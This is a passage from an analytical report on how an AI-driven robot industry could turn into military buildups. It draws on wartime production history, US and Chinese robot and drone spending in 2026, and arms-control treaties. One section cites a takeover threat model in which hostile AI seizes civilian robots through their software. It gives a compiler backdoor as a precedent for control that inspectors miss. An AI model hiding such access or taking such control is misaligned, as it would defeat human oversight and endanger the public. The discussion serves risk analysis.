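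McNamara's rule for planning is more worrying than the bad numbers. He said that security required preparing for a "worst plausible case," and that in a sense it didn't matter whether the Soviet Union was really trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States. A country that follows this rule arms against what its rival could do. Satellites eventually limited the worst case for missiles, because launch sites are hard to hide. But if a rival has many civilian factories that could be converted to military production, the worst plausible case includes whatever they could make after a few months of conversion, and better satellites wouldn't do much to limit that.

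### From the order to the weapon

Weapons take time to produce after a country decides to arm. The United States made fewer than 4,000 civilian and military planes in 1938, and Weapons and Warfare reports that output peaked at 96,000 in 1944. On average, output doubled about every 16 months over those six years. One industry can grow that fast by taking workers, steel and machine tools from others, so this isn't evidence that a whole economy could.

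Foreign money started the growth of American aircraft production. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war, and by September 1940 Britain planned to buy over 14,000. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the air force history, suggests that these orders brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. The aircraft factories' floor space grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million at the start of 1941.

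The American government's own orders nearly stopped in the summer after Roosevelt's speech. In June 1940, Congress cut the limit on profits from aircraft contracts from 12 percent of cost to 8 percent, and the manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They were also afraid of being left with empty plants if the emergency ended soon, and wanted to deduct the cost of the plants from their taxes over five years instead of sixteen to twenty. Seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. In October, Congress gave the manufacturers most of what they wanted. The government paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants during the war.

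By July 1941, Congress had provided the money or authority to buy all 50,000 planes. Car companies had begun building engine plants and preparing to make parts for bombers. Yet when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war came mainly from older plants that had expanded in 1940 and 1941.

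Most of the car industry's conversion came after Pearl Harbor. Before then, car companies had been reluctant to give up a good market, and aircraft companies had tried to keep them out of aircraft production because they feared new competitors. After the attack, the government ordered construction crews to work around the clock and contracted for six more huge assembly plants. In Chicago, Dodge built an engine plant with about as much floor space as the whole aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. But the United States had most of the factory capacity it needed within a year of entering the war, which it couldn't have done if it had started building in December 1941.

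Plans were also much too optimistic. The United States planned to make 12,899 military planes in the nine months after June 1940 but made only 6,933. One company spent $23 million of public money on a plant in New Orleans that delivered two planes before the war ended. There were similar delays after the Korean War began. In a letter of April 30, 1951, Truman counted $47.6 billion that Congress had voted or he had recommended for the fiscal year, but he expected to spend only $19.4 billion of it by the end of June. According to Denain and Rivière, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge amounts of government money.

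The war in Ukraine suggests that the delay depends heavily on the weapon. Suppose the small workshops that first made video-piloted drones for the war began at 20,000 a year. Reaching 2 million a year would then require a hundredfold increase. Denain and Rivière found that American and European production of artillery shells grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take almost nine years.

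Denain and Rivière give a growth rate for drones of only 1.32 times a year, but that figure probably covers all the world's drones, most of which have nothing to do with the war. It's close to the 1.29 times a year that their doubling time for all drones implies.

Drone makers can buy motors, cameras and batteries from suppliers that already sell them widely, while shell makers need forges and explosives plants, which have few other customers in peacetime. But Ukraine was also fighting off an invasion, while American and European governments were supplying someone else's war, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the product. Still, the contrast suggests that even a country with a large civilian robot industry would have to wait for weapons that need specialized plants, such as interceptors.

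### Buying capacity instead of weapons

Some leaders who expected trouble deliberately chose factories over weapons. Late in 1940, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, said the country needed the capacity to supply a war, because making all the planes before the fighting began would leave it with far more than it could use, many of them obsolete. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Robert Lovett, then an adviser to the secretary of war, judged an air force more by what its factories could keep supplying than by the planes it already had. By March 1941, the army's main striking force had only 38 first-line planes fit for combat.

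Kennedy's spare capacity for producing Minuteman missiles followed the same reasoning, and so, in a way, did the Soviet decision to wait for a better missile. These governments feared their rivals and still acted roughly as the arithmetic of growth implies they should. This is probably the best historical evidence against the idea that rivalry forces immediate mass production.

It's weaker than it looks, though, because these countries were safe enough to wait. The United States had an ocean on each side in 1940, and Britain was still fighting. The Soviet Union already had shorter-range missiles. A government that expected a large drone force to arrive within days would find it much harder to accept Marshall's 38 planes.

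Spare capacity also creates a reason to place orders. In 1940, planners realized that once the army and navy had all the planes they had ordered, a peacetime force would need so few replacements that most of the new factories would stand idle. General Henry Arnold, who ran the Air Corps, proposed buying another 15,000 planes to keep the factories busy. He suggested sending the old planes to South America, giving them away or melting them down. His colleagues preferred to enlarge the Air Corps. Marshall had wanted the capacity so that the country wouldn't stockpile planes, but within months it had become a reason for a bigger air force.

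Robot factories should face less of this pressure. Only air forces wanted heavy bombers, but a plant that makes general-purpose robots can sell them to warehouses in peacetime. Plants that make only weapons would still need weapons orders to stay open.

When the threat goes away, orders can fall quickly. The United States began cutting its aircraft programs during 1944, and the workforce at plants under the air force's supervision shrank by more than 20 percent that year. Denain and Rivière find that wartime production in general dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared. But after the Korean War, American military spending never fell back to its pre-1950 level, even after adjusting for inflation. The enemies of the United States had surrendered in 1945, but its rivalry with the Soviet Union continued after the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. A buildup that began during a US-China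 crisis would be more like the Korean War buildup, because the two countries would still be rivals when the crisis ended.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Robots would remove much of what made past buildups unpopular. In 1950 Truman's economic advisers thought the country could afford substantial new programs without serious harm to living standards, but they warned that many people believed higher defense spending had to mean an equal fall in living standards, along with higher taxes and more controls. When the army recalled individual reservists for Korea, many of them World War II veterans, the press, the public and Congress protested strongly. A robot force would need no reservists, and automated factories would build it without taking workers away from making cars.

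Early weapons orders would still slow the growth of industry. If voters in 1950 feared a bigger sacrifice than the economists expected, voters after AGI might also resist spending that requires little sacrifice.

Taxes could become a weaker limit on military spending. Germany fell behind in the naval race partly because its politicians couldn't agree on how to raise more revenue. If output doubled every year and a government kept collecting the same share of it, its revenue would double every year without a new tax. This assumes the government could tax whoever owns the machines. It also wouldn't help a country catch up if its rival's revenue was doubling too.

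After AGI, company owners could still hold up weapons production by refusing to cooperate, but a worker's refusal would matter much less because factories would no longer need the worker. Aircraft companies once held up most orders for a summer without any workers going on strike. Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce engines because some would go to Britain, so the government went to Packard, which agreed. If only two or three firms had AI good enough to run a weapons industry, the government might not find another willing firm, and an owner's refusal would matter more than Ford's did.

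Voters and newspapers held back spending on these buildups before a shock and demanded it afterward. In Britain in 1909 and in the United States after the attack on France, the public wanted weapons faster than the experts had planned. A government that depended less on its citizens might arm more steadily, neither waiting for a shock nor rushing after one.

The delays would shrink after AGI, though perhaps not all at the same rate. Robots could build a factory faster than construction crews did in 1941, and AI could draw up contracts in minutes, but a legislature might still spend a summer debating profits. Britain took about ten years to respond to Germany's first navy law. A rival whose economy doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time. In a delay as long as the six months between the invasion of South Korea and the final vote on the $43 billion, it would grow by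 about 40 percent.

This is the main reason to doubt that governments would again wait for an invasion before placing large orders. Officials who thought a late start would be fatal might begin while the evidence was still poor, as American missile planners did. The United States lost time by waiting until May 1940, but it turned out to have enough left. Officials after AGI couldn't be sure of that. They also couldn't be sure that the rival's weapons existed, since many of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared in 1960 did not.

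## Current practice: how far civilian and military robot production are already joined

A country can count its rival's missiles by satellite, but it is harder to tell military robots from civilian ones. The two can share factories and parts, be the same machines, or run the same software. Each kind of overlap gives a government a different way to turn a civilian robot buildout into an army, and gives its rival a different amount of warning.

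### Factories, machines and software

Carmakers are the best example of shared factories. Electric cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, cameras and chips for steering around obstacles. Cheung (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, describes several of China's leading electric-car companies moving into robots for that reason. BYD makes 80 percent of the core components itself, including gearboxes and torque sensors, which cuts costs by 30 to 40 percent. Another carmaker, GAC, reused the torque-control software from its cars and reportedly finished its humanoid's force-control system nine months faster than the industry average.

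Weapons makers and civilian robot makers buy from some of the same suppliers. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, Russia's V2U attack drones use Nvidia's Jetson Orin chips and identify targets without a human operator. *Embodied AI*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that the Chinese humanoid makers Unitree and UBTech were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor.

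In the first part of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman estimated that a converted car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He based the estimate on weight, and that calculation is about right. The world makes roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year, and at a ton and a half each, that is enough material for a billion 135-kilogram robots. But gearboxes would run short long before steel did. Tesla's Optimus humanoid uses 14 harmonic reducers, a light and very precise type of gearbox, and one Japanese company has held 80 percent of the international market for them, according to Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

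Armies may be able to use some civilian robots without converting them. According to a summary by Vision of Humanity, Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus, argues that most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight directly. A robot that carries boxes in a warehouse can also carry shells to a gun. It would break down sooner in mud and rain than a robot designed for soldiers, but that matters less if the army can replace it cheaply. Combat robots are usually more specialized, although small drones are an exception.

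Shared software is the least visible overlap between civilian and military robot production. In March 2025 a team of UBTech humanoids worked in a Zeekr car factory, lifting boxes and assembling parts. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that the robots ran on a reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1, a language model from China that anyone can download and modify. An army could adapt the same model for its own robots, and anyone able to change the model that runs a team of robots can change what the whole team does.

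Shulman thinks a takeover wouldn't require a formal military because hostile AI that controlled the software would already control the civilian machines. He told Patel that an arms-race mentality makes this more likely because governments in a hurry worry too little about the downsides of a huge robot industry.

Patel also cited a precedent for hiding such control. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a secret way into computers that ran it. He had put it in the compiler, the program that translates readable code into machine instructions, so nobody could have found it by reading Unix's own code. If AI systems wrote the tools that other programmers rely on, human inspectors could read the code of every robot in a country and still miss a secret way in.

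A rival gets the most warning when a government has to convert factories, since that takes months and requires large orders for parts. Moving warehouse robots to a border might take days, and satellites could probably see it. A software update could take seconds and leave nothing for satellites to see. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that governments can count each other's planes and tanks, but that without fighting it's very hard to know whose swarming algorithm is better.

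### China: a huge civilian industry and little evidence of orders

China has far more of this convertible capacity than the United States. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in American factories, according to Vision of Humanity. China's share of the world's new installations rose from 14 percent to 52 percent in the decade to 2022. MERICS counts 12,800 humanoids made in China in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's output. Denain and Rivière estimate the world total at 16,000, which would put China's share at 80 percent. Urbanski says American manufacturers sold fewer than 500 humanoids in total.

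China's government has made *embodied AI*, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, a priority in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Officials aim to double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030. A national venture fund and three regional ones have set aside a trillion yuan, about €120 billion, to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some provinces pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects.

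Provinces also compete to produce the next national champion, in what Cheung calls a "subsidy race." The city of Suzhou offers up to 200 million yuan to a robotics research institution, and Zhejiang subsidizes home robots for consumers. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare this to the subsidies for electric cars, where local governments wasted enormous sums on too many factories but China ended up with the world's leading industry. About 150 Chinese companies now make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war.

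Excess robot factories would be bad for investors but useful to an army. In 1940, American planners ordered more planes partly to keep new plants from standing idle, and Beijing could place military orders with struggling robot companies for a similar reason. Many of these companies now try to distance themselves from military work, but MERICS expects that to become harder because of *military-civil fusion*, China's national strategy of developing civilian and military technology together.

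It is much less clear how many commercial robots the Chinese army actually buys. The evidence that people cite is of very different quality:

- **Policy:** Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy of 2015, divided robots into three groups, one of which covered machines for hazardous or military use. Military robots have therefore been part of the plan for over a decade, but a category in a plan isn't an order.
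- **Commentary:** Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list a stronger military among Beijing's five goals for embodied AI. They rely on *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, which imagines robots that make their own decisions in battle and keep fighting when the enemy jams their radios. The army evidently takes the idea seriously, but newspapers don't set its budget.
- **Displays:** Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and the army's parade in Beijing in September 2025 included four-legged robots. A parade needs only a few machines that work for an afternoon.
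- **Testing and development:** Cheung testified that the army is developing drone swarms, robotic infantry and underwater drones, and Urbanski says that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centers. These claims would be the most important if they came with numbers of robots or the names of units.

Drone light shows prove that Chinese companies can make and launch a great many drones, but not that they can control a swarm in combat. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, mentions shows of more than 30,000 coordinated drones when he argues that China leads the world in swarm-control software. The drones in a show follow a script, whereas drones in a swarm, as Scharre uses the term, adapt together to what the enemy does, which is a much harder problem.

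A contract with a price and a delivery date would be better evidence than any of the above. China publishes far fewer of its contracts than the United States, which publishes many, so an American analyst can't conclude much from failing to find a Chinese one. Analysts looking for Soviet missile sites in 1960 had the same problem and greatly overestimated how many there were.

### The United States: a large request and a small bill

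In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group has absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. The request was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total request for drones and counter-drone technologies at $75 billion, or 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion defense request.

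But the Pentagon put only $1 billion of the group's money in its regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without votes from the other party. By November, a reconciliation bill looked very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass one.

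The Senate committee's bill would give drones much less money. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but about 18 times what the group had the year before. Congress hadn't passed the bill by early December.

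| Program | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | $226 million | Received |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested, almost all through reconciliation |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $3 billion more | In the Senate committee's bill |
| 30 robotic ships for the Navy | About $1.2 billion | Planned purchase |
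| Autonomous ground vehicles for the Marine Corps | Nearly $20 million | Production contract |
| Army humanoid competition | Up to $1.74 million | Five winners named |

Even the full request was for research and development money, not for mass-producing robots. It would have made up about a sixth of the $343.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists for research, development and testing in the Pentagon's total budget request. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained that the military can buy equipment with such money but typically doesn't buy a large lot of any one thing. If the group had spent it all on drones at $5,000 each, it would have gotten almost 11 million, compared with the 300,000 that a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for by 2027.

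The Pentagon also asked for $20.2 billion, up from $1.5 billion, for loans to companies that manufacture critical technologies. Together with the research money, this looks a lot like Marshall's preference in 1940 for factories over stockpiles. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller at the time, said officials put programs in the reconciliation request partly because the technology was changing quickly and they wanted freedom over when to spend. The loans, like the drones, were in trouble because $20 billion of their funding depended on reconciliation.

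The US military already buys some robots. The Navy intends to buy 30 medium-sized robotic ships from three companies, at an average of $40 million each (Harper, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships*, September 2026). In June, the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, for air defense units (Williams, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, 2026). Both purchases involve small numbers of specialized machines, which is very different from how a country would buy if it wanted a robot army soon.

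The Senate committee's bill includes $32 billion for additional interceptors, about five times the $6.2 billion it lists for drones and counter-drone systems, although some drone money may be elsewhere in the bill. This report counts interceptors as part of a military buildup, so the United States has already started ordering one part of that buildup in quantity. But a civilian robot industry could do less to speed up interceptor production than any other part of the buildup.

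Commercial humanoids get almost no military funding. In August 2025 the US Army opened a competition for companies that could turn them into prototypes for work alongside soldiers. It offered prizes of up to $490,000, with another $1.25 million for possible follow-on awards (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The follow-on money would buy about 40 humanoids at $30,000 each. On September 29, 2026, the Army announced five winners, including IHMC Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Alex (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). The Army is using the competition to test whether commercial humanoids can do military work, not to buy a robot force.

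### Two supply chains that need each other

So far the rivalry has probably changed where the two countries buy parts more than how many military robots they order. Congress passed the American Security Drone Act in 2023 to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and the Pentagon's loans are partly meant to secure other suppliers. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints, and it has tightened its export controls on rare earths since 2025. More than 80,000 components in American weapons depend on minerals that China controls.

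China has its own weak points. MERICS finds that most of its major robot companies work with Nvidia's products in some way, and that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. One Chinese ranking of robot components gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, though it gives American companies an A for computation and data processing.

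If that is right, neither country could build a very large robot force this year without parts from the other or from the other's trading partners. This dependence limits mass production, but it may not last. Each government has a reason to build a complete supply chain of its own, which would add factories that it could later convert to military production. Making magnets at home, for example, can look defensive, but it would also remove one obstacle to a fast military buildup.

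AGI might remove this constraint quickly, since much of what China lacks in ball screws is engineering skill. Cheung's testimony describes dozens of steps of turning, heating and grinding to extremely fine tolerances, done by skilled workers with special machines. AGI could supply the skill soon after it arrived, but the machines would take longer.

### Is rivalry the reason?

American officials do mention rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites "the threat posed by increasingly aligned adversaries" and lists China first, then Russia, Iran and North Korea. In a budget document quoted in GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*, the Pentagon says its drone funding would protect against cheap drones from "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors."

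Statements like these are weak evidence, because almost every defense budget names enemies, whether or not those enemies prompted the spending. The lists are also broad. A militia with a few hundred drones would be a good reason to buy drone defenses even if China made no robots.

Recent wars explain at least as much of the American spending. The committee writes that military operations in 2026 exposed thin stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity and slow purchases of new technology. It also complains that the military has been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields. Those surely include Ukraine, where, by Ferguson's account, drones now cause most Russian casualties. Rogers said that any reconciliation bill would have to be smaller and deal with "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created." The cost of those wars competed with drones for money, even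 though the wars had helped make the case for drones.

Replicator is better evidence of rivalry's effect on drone buying, because it buys drones mainly for the Pacific and so is mostly about China. The United States would probably still buy some drones without a Chinese threat, but fewer and with shorter range.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe five goals behind China's robot buildout. The first is economic growth, followed by care and labor for an aging population. According to Urbanski, China will have 250 million fewer people by 2050 and will lose at least a quarter of its workforce. The other goals are military strength, making other countries dependent on Chinese robots, and AGI, which some influential Chinese researchers think AI can reach only by learning from the physical world.

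Cheung counted keywords in 30 Chinese robotics policies from 2015 to 2025. "Industrial supply chain" appeared 180 times, medical robotics 66 times, and special-purpose robots 48 times. The special-purpose group includes military robots as well as machines for rescue and other dangerous work. Cheung also notes that a 2016 government plan called for making more robot parts in China, before the first Trump administration restricted exports to the country. Beijing may not publish its military plans, so the counts can't rule out such plans. But the counts make it hard to argue that China built this industry mainly because of the United States. China would very likely have a large robot industry even if the two countries were on good terms.

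Difficulty recruiting soldiers is another reason to want military robots, whatever a rival is building. Urbanski points to Germany, which struggles to find enough volunteers to reach its target of 260,000 soldiers, and to Russia, with about 1.4 million dead and wounded in Ukraine. A government with too few young people might order robots even in peacetime. This reason would become stronger after AGI if robots became cheaper than soldiers.

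### An arms race or a contest over adoption

Ferguson thinks the United States is losing an arms race with China, and he expects superpower status to require investments comparable to those in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He compares the American goal of 300,000 drones with the 8 to 15 million that Chinese manufacturers should produce this year. But the American goal is for military drones, while the Chinese figure seems to include drones of every kind, most of which are probably for photographers, farmers and other civilians. The Chinese figure is therefore a good measure of what China could convert to military use, but not of how many drones its army has.

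Scharre disagrees that this is an arms race. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that AI was only about 1 percent of the US defense budget, and that the two countries are competing over whose military can adopt it better. He compares AI with tanks and airplanes, where having them first, or even having the best ones, mattered less than working out how to use them.

The 2026 budgets only partly support Scharre's view. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone was 3.6 percent of the Pentagon's total, a 240-fold increase in one year, so the government seems to care about this spending. If Congress had agreed to the request, Scharre's number would have been out of date within months. But the $6.2 billion that the Senate committee lists for drones and counter-drone systems is about 0.6 percent of its bill. These categories don't match his exactly, since not every drone uses AI and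 the military uses AI for much besides drones.

Other news from 2026 fits his view better. The Navy announced its robotic ships less than a week after setting up a center to work out how to use robots in combat. The Senate committee's complaint about battlefield lessons is also about adoption. Cheung expects the Chinese army's centralized command to slow its move to autonomous weapons. China also hasn't fought a war since 1979, so its officers have had few chances to learn what works.

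Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which changed everything armies did without being weapons themselves. If he is right, the 1 percent figure means less than it seems to, because an army spends little on electricity but can't operate without it. The request to fund autonomy through a single $54.6 billion office is more like funding a weapons program. The Senate committee says it spread its drone money across the military services, which is more like how a government would pay for electricity.

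The spending so far doesn't look like an arms race like that of 1909, when Britain ordered battleships in response to particular German ones. Neither government has publicly tied its orders to a count of the other's robots. The amounts are also small. The committee puts its whole defense bill at 3.22 percent of American output, so even the full $54.6 billion would have been about a sixth of 1 percent. A state that put a tenth of its output into arms, as in the earlier arithmetic, would be spending about 60 times that share.

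There is also a race to build factories and control supply chains, and the evidence for this race is much stronger. It could later become a race for weapons, or it could continue for years as ordinary industrial competition, as happened with electric cars.

### What today's orders can predict

Orders for humanoids are tiny today, but the robots are still ineffective and expensive, so the lack of demand doesn't show that governments would hold back after AGI. UBTech's founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, and researchers at Stanford found that AI-powered robots still fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Vision of Humanity. Most Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, while one Chinese securities firm calculates that a factory would need to pay 160,000 yuan or less to earn its money back in two years.

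The small budgets also reflect limits that AGI would change. The Pentagon now has to choose between drones, missiles and fighter jets, and the factories that build its robots are short of skilled workers and parts.

Government habits are more likely to carry over. The Pentagon made its request in April, and the Senate committee published a much smaller figure in November. An authoritarian government might move faster, but China's provinces have also funded duplicate factories that Beijing didn't plan.

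The US government asked to expand one autonomy program 240-fold in a single year, even though it faced no immediate attack from China and had no robots that could win a war on their own. The obstacle was Congress rather than caution in the Pentagon. The request is a warning because, after AGI, officials would have much better robots to ask for and a stronger argument that waiting was dangerous.

Today's industries also suggest why each side might fear that delay would help the other. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. If whole economies differed by the same ratio and doubled every year, China would be a little over three years ahead, though robot installations are a crude measure of industrial capacity. The United States is ahead in the software that would make those robots useful. An American president could therefore fear China's factories,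 while China's leaders could fear that American AI would soon make those factories much less of an advantage.

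## Agreements between rivals: precedents and proposals

If Washington fears China's factories and Beijing fears American software, both may prefer a treaty to an arms race. But a treaty on military robots would also have to address civilian ones, because a factory that legally makes warehouse robots could switch to military robots and exceed the treaty's limits within months, even if inspectors had counted every existing weapon. Arms control specialists call this *breakout*, a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden arsenal before others can respond.

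Suppose a treaty allows each country 100,000 military robots, and each already has that many, along with factories that make a million civilian robots a month. One country decides to cheat by converting its factories. They make nothing for the three months this takes, then make military robots at the same rate as they made civilian ones. Reaching ten times the cap requires another 900,000 robots, which takes 27 days, so the whole breakout takes a little under four months.

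Other assumptions about the factories give very different answers.

| What the cheating country does | Months to convert | Military robots made per month | Time to reach ten times the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only a small arms plant | 0 | 5,000 | 15 years |
| Converts a tenth of its civilian factories | 3 | 100,000 | 12 months |
| Converts all of them | 3 | 1 million | 3.9 months |
| Converts all of them after output has doubled twice | 3 | 4 million | 3.2 months |
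| Converts all of them with tools and parts ready | 0.5 | 1 million | 1.4 months |

Most of a breakout is spent converting factories, so higher output hardly shortens it. A government could shorten it a lot by preparing, and storing tools and parts would not break a rule about robots. Converting only a tenth of the factories is slow, but the rest keep working as usual, so the rival might take longer to notice.

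The rival can convert its factories too, so the cheater's advantage settles at monthly output multiplied by the rival's delay in responding. At a million robots a month, that is about 230,000 robots if the rival notices and responds within a week, 1 million if it takes a month, and 6 million if its legislature spends six months on the question. Lowering the treaty's cap from 100,000 robots to 10,000 would not reduce this advantage, because it doesn't depend on the size of the cap.

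Inspectors would do better to watch factories for signs of conversion than to count robots. In the hold-or-build game, a shorter delay makes building alone less valuable. The example probably makes cheating look a little too easy, since armed robots need explosives and ammunition, which few civilian plants make. A treaty could put inspectors in the plants that do make them, though this would do less to limit robots that only scout or carry supplies.

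### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to end an increasingly expensive race to build warships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building any for ten years. Aircraft carriers had a separate, smaller tonnage limit.

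The treaty named the ships each navy could keep but provided for no inspectors. The parties promised to tell each other when they started a replacement and how big it would be. Some governments later understated their ships' weights. But a battleship took years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could find, so hiding a fleet of them was hardly possible.

The race moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches but didn't limit their number. Navies built many, mostly right at the limit. A treaty signed in London in 1930 capped cruisers too. Japan then built the Mogami class with 6-inch guns, which put the ships in a different category, and from 1939 gave them the 8-inch guns their designers had planned for.

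The Washington Naval Treaty addressed convertible capacity by banning peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Japan instead built convertible ships for its navy, starting two submarine tenders in 1934 and 1935 that shipyards could turn into light aircraft carriers. Converting one of them into the carrier *Zuihō* took about a year. Converting a robot factory to military production might take three months, and no one could tell from the machines it was making that it was already partly converted.

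Many officers in the Japanese navy had resented the ratio from the start, and Japan came to demand equality. In December 1934 it legally withdrew from the treaty by giving the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Two years was decent warning for navies that needed three or four to build a battleship. But if output doubled every year, it would quadruple during the notice period, and a country could wait until the last day to convert its factories to military production.

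### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had far better inspections. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990, mainly to make a surprise attack with massed armor impossible. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 armored combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
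- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, each country told the others every year what forces it had and where they were. The others could inspect a share of the declared sites at short notice and watch the destruction of surplus weapons. They could also ask to inspect undeclared sites, though the host could refuse. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, far more than under any earlier conventional arms treaty.

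The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before it signed, which kept them out of the count. It also put three army divisions under the navy and argued that coastal defense forces were exempt, a claim it dropped in June 1991. These maneuvers annoyed the other parties but didn't endanger them much, because tanks in Siberia would have needed weeks of rail transport to reach the front.

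Some of the treaty's rules could apply almost directly to robots. Parties had to list "look-alikes," vehicles built on the same chassis as a troop carrier but unable to carry an infantry squad, and let inspectors see them. They could also convert a limited number of tanks into vehicles such as bulldozers and fire engines, following set procedures. A robot treaty could likewise list the civilian models that most resemble military ones. But inspectors could see the physical differences between a troop carrier and its look-alike, whereas a military robot and a civilian one might differ only in their software.

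Other rules in the treaty would fail if applied to military robots. The treaty exempted weapons still being manufactured, so it put no limit on factories. Inspectors also had no right to enter rooms whose only doors were two meters wide or less, because no tank would fit through, though most drones would.

Politics ended this treaty too. Its limits were based on two equal blocs, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. The parties agreed on an adapted version in 1999, but NATO members wouldn't ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The NATO members then suspended their own participation.

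Both treaties collapsed because a party decided that limits it had once accepted no longer suited it, not because inspectors found a secret arsenal. An industrial explosion could end a robot treaty the same way much sooner, because even a modest difference in growth rates would upset an agreed ratio within a few years.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recounts, tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. China never joined. Negotiators who want to limit robots will therefore start with less arms control in force than their predecessors had in 1990, though the inspection methods still exist.

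### Counting chips instead of robots

Inspecting military robots closely would be hard even if both governments wanted a treaty, because an inspector who takes a drone apart may learn how to defeat it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements on AI, but predicts that detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

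Large computers stay in one place, which makes them easier to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because developers will probably need more of it as AI becomes more capable. Governments could control where the hardware goes, redesign it to help enforce the rules, or both.

Such controls could be used to stop AI from getting that far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI they already have. If the limits came early enough, robots would never run the factories. Human workers could still make hundreds of millions of drones, so such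 an agreement would slow the industrial explosion but not prevent a drone race.

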